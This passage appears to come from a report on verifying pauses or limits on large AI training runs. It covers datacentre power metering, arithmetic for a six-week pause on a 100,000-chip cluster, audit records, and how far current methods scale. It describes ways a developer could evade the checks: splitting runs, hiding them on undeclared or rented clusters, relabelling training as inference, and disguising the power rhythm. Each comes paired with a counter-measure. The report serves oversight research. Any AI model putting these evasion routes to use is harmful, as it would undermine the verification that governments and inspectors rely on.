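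A meter on the building's main supply would be much easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) set the false-alarm rate at 1% for each five-minute sample. That would produce about three false alarms a day, so they combined samples, which cut the rate to about 0.1% per day. The best disguise they found was to make the rhythm irregular. This hid training in up to 73% of the samples but nearly doubled the computing needed to train a small model.

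Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so their detection rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. Because the meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, a scientific calculation with a similar cycle, or requests that arrive at regular intervals, could also set it off.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Suppose a developer announces that it did no large pretraining for six weeks, much like the delay Anthropic announced in November. The developer in this example has 100,000 H100s, and "large" means at least 10^25 operations. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory. In Gensyn's comparison, standard training software achieved between 27% and 41% of that, so 40% is a reasonable but slightly generous assumption. Six weeks is about 3.6 million seconds, which gives

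100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.6 million ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

That would be enough for about 14 runs of the forbidden size, and it also exceeds 10^26 operations, the size above which developers had to report a run to the US government under an executive order that was in effect until January 2025. The whole cluster could finish one forbidden run in about three days, or 7% of it could do so over the six weeks. To rule out such a run, the developer has to account for more than 93% of the cluster's working time, so records that leave 10% unexplained would not be enough.

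| Record | What it would help to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and serial numbers | How much the cluster could have done | Leaves out chips elsewhere |
| List of every job, with a hash sent to an outsider each day | What each chip was supposed to be doing | Staff can give a job a false label |
| Transcripts of the smaller research runs | That those runs were as small as claimed | Covers only declared runs |
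| Random snapshots of chip memory | That no other model was in training | Needs the chip software that Shavit proposed |
| Readings from an outside power meter | That no large run went on under another name | May miss a run on a small part of the cluster |

The transcripts matter because the developer could split one large pretraining run into ten small ones, each starting from the weights where the previous one ended, and present them as "smaller-scale research". To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the inspector can reproduce.

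If the developer did the forbidden run on an undeclared second cluster, none of these records would reveal it, even if they were all true. At the same speed, about 6,900 H100s could complete the run in six weeks. If each needs 1.1 kilowatts, the figure in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the site would use less than 8 megawatts, compared with 110 for the declared cluster. The developer could also rent the chips from several cloud companies, none of which would see a run big enough to report.

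Finding that cluster takes other kinds of evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists satellite and thermal images, patterns in electricity use, and rewards for insiders who report a hidden site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. That record might reveal a large file of weights arriving, unless somebody carried it in on a disk. A second cluster could also contribute indirectly by producing training data for the first. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that issue receipts for their work, lists this as an unsolved problem.

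The developer could instead keep the run in the declared cluster and label it as inference. If all 100,000 chips took part for three days, a power meter would probably expose it. If 7% of them worked on it for six weeks, detection would be much less certain. Kimpson and colleagues' method detected every run they tested, but the smallest made up 20% of the data centre's AI load. Separate meters for each row of machines would help, because the run would then dominate a few of the readings. The inspector could also pick some of the supposed inference jobs at random, ask for their questions and answers, and repeat a few on the same model.

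As with Anthropic's delay, even complete records of the cluster's work could not show when pretraining would otherwise have started.

### What works at full scale

By late 2026 the published experiments were still far smaller than the training runs they would have to check:

| Method | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|
| Exact replay of training steps | 1.6 billion weights, 48 GPUs |
| Fingerprints with 1% of updates replayed | 2 billion weights, 2 GPUs |
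| Safety test with a signed result | 8 billion weights, ordinary processors |
| Counters built into chips | 8 GPUs |
| Probe on the power cable | 1 GPU |
| Meter for a whole data centre | Simulation |

Gensyn's run took about 4 × 10^21 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of data. A run of 10^26 operations is about 26,000 times larger. The slowdown might not grow with size, since it shrank slightly in Gensyn's tests as the company added machines. But a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run is unlikely to accept even a fivefold slowdown. A 19% overhead would be easier to accept, if it holds for thousands of chips.

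Sealed computing is the closest to practical use, because customers can already buy the hardware or rent it from cloud companies. A developer could probably run a signed test of a large model on it today. Chips that log their own training, a worldwide register of chip owners, and meters that an inspector controls exist mainly as proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that many mechanisms exist as concepts or early designs and far fewer are ready to deploy. The top assurance level for AI audits, AAL-4, depends on hardware checks of this kind.

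The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, concluding that even under pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Verification may also need only a modest staff. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of around 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

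That estimate depends on dangerous models continuing to need very large runs. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggest that every such policy may have a breaking point, a training-run size below which governments can no longer enforce it. Better algorithms bring runs closer to that size. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a run that used to take 10^26 operations takes 10^25, and inspectors have to examine roughly ten times as many chips to catch it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt would therefore have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power. Restrictions on algorithms are harder to check with a meter or a register of chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard.
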